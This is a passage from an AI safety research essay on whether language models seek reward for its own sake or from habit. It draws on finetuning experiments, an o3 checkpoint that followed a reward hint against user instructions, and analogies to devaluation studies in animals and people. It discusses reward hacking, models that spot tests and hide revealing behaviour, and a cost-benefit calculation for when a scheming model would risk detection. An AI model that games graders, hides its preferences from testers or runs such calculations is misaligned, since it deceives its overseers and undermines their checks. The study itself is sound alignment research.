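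Højmark and colleagues used controls of this sort when they built models loyal to a grader, to users or to OpenAI's leadership. They warn that so little finetuning may teach surface patterns rather than deep preferences, so a method that works on these models could still miss an aim that formed over a long training run. A reward optimiser made by Turner's recipe would have the same limitation.

### Models that recognise the experiment

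A model that cares about its grader has a reason to work out what the experimenter hopes to see. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model followed the users' preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that choice. It behaved like a model aiming at the task or the user, but its reasoning was entirely about the grader. A reward-seeker could behave this way in every row of the table if it believed that the person running the test was the real grader.

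The problem is worst when the experiment depends on convincing a model that nobody is grading it. People rarely tell a model this in real use, so saying it suggests a test. Instilling the belief through documents avoids the announcement, and Højmark and colleagues found no clear case in which a model doubted what it had learned this way. They are unsure whether this will last. A more capable model might notice that someone had changed its beliefs and hide the behaviour that would reveal its preferences.

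### Reward as an end or as a means

As long as graders can affect a model's future, a model that wants reward only to protect some other goal has as much reason to pursue high scores as one that wants reward for its own sake. The two should behave differently if scores continue to appear but can no longer influence training or deployment. The model that wants reward for its own sake would keep pursuing high scores, while the other would have no reason to.

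The usual way to look for this difference is an honesty test, such as Mallen and Shlegeris's proposal to offer the model high reward for a harmful act. Bronson Schoen doubted that such a test could work on o3's late checkpoint, because almost any task led the model to reason at length about the task's real purpose, with layers of guesses about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted. He thought such reasoning could justify nearly any choice, so the choice would reveal little about the model's motive.

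He gave another reason in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*. A model might first seek reward to protect a long-term goal. Seeking reward directly works so well in capabilities training that the model may come to do it without thinking about the goal. It would then act like a model that wants reward for its own sake, even in an honesty test, although the goal could still matter in other situations.

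A critic in the same discussion thought o3's behaviour was more revealing than this. The late checkpoint followed a stray hint about reward against the user's instructions, and the critic argued that only a model close to wanting reward for its own sake would do so. It would be foolish for a model with a coherent long-term plan, which would gain almost nothing, because developers can easily train such behaviour out and might remove the underlying motive too.

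Schoen replied that the model had little to lose. No training had yet penalised it for seeming misaligned, and it often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the testers wanted it to follow the hint. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said nearly all responses would be checked. He also thought a model could correctly expect developers not to undertake expensive retraining over a toy task.

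The disagreement comes down to a probability. Let g be what a scheming model gains by following the hint, L what it loses if developers train its goal away, and p the chance that following the hint leads them to do so. The model follows the hint if

g > p × L

If L is 1,000 times g, the hint is worth following only when p is below 0.1%. The critic assumes that p is higher than this, but Schoen thinks the model could reasonably estimate it as close to zero. The released o3 is some evidence for Schoen's view, because it still hacked its reward in ordinary use and its developers had deployed it anyway. The critic's argument would be stronger for an act that developers would be sure to punish severely.

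Schoen doesn't believe this checkpoint was secretly pursuing a long-term plan, because he thinks it wasn't capable enough to pursue one coherently. He worries that developers will see a model openly seeking reward in a few tests and conclude that it has no further goal.

### When habits and goals mix

The table treats habits and aims as alternatives, but a single action can come from both. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that psychologists have long seen them as two ends of a spectrum. A simple model gives the log-odds that an agent special-cases a test as

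h + w × v

where h is the strength of the habit, v is how much more reward the agent expects from special-casing than from honest work, and w is how much the agent cares about that difference. Outcome devaluation is an attempt to reduce v to zero. With w set to 2, the rates of special-casing are:

| Strength of habit | Before devaluation (v = 1) | After successful devaluation (v = 0) | After weak devaluation (v = 0.8) |
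|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 95% | 73% | 93% |
| h = 3 | 99% | 95% | 99% |

Both agents give reward the same weight, and successful devaluation lowers each agent's log-odds of special-casing by 2. But the agent with the stronger habit still special-cases 95% of the time, so a researcher who checked only whether the behaviour stopped would conclude that this agent wasn't pursuing reward. After weak devaluation, both agents appear to act from habit.

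Weak devaluation has misled researchers studying people. In several experiments, participants ate a food until they were full but kept pressing a key to earn more of it, which looked like habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that some participants still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment on 107 students, using money instead of food so that the devalued outcome cost the students something. Most students adjusted their behaviour, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who seemed to act from habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions or to have been less affected by the devaluation.

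An agent can also acquire a belief that changes only some of the actions it should affect. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, and then made them ill once. The rats cut back on the action just before the reward, but they reduced the earlier action only if they had tasted the sugar water again. Højmark and colleagues similarly found that their models could state a new belief but often didn't use it while coding, and they changed their finetuning to make the belief easier to recall. An agent given a new belief about its grader might seem to ignore it at the start of a long task but act on it just before submitting its work.

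The amount of training does not reliably predict whether behaviour will be goal-directed or habitual. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which rats acted from goals after moderate training and from habit after extensive training, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which extensive training produced no habit. Bouton's experiments suggest that predictability matters. Rats formed a habit when every tone that signalled food led to food, but when only about half did, their pressing was still goal-directed after more than 1,000 rewarded presses. Whether reliable graders likewise leave language models with more habits is an open question.

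Bouton also found that a habit suppresses the goal without erasing it, and that moving a rat to a new place or giving it unexpected food can bring the goal back. If language models are similar, a model that doesn't respond to a change in its grader's preferences on familiar coding tasks might respond to it on unfamiliar ones. Researchers would need to run the experiment in each row of the table in several settings before calling a behaviour a habit.
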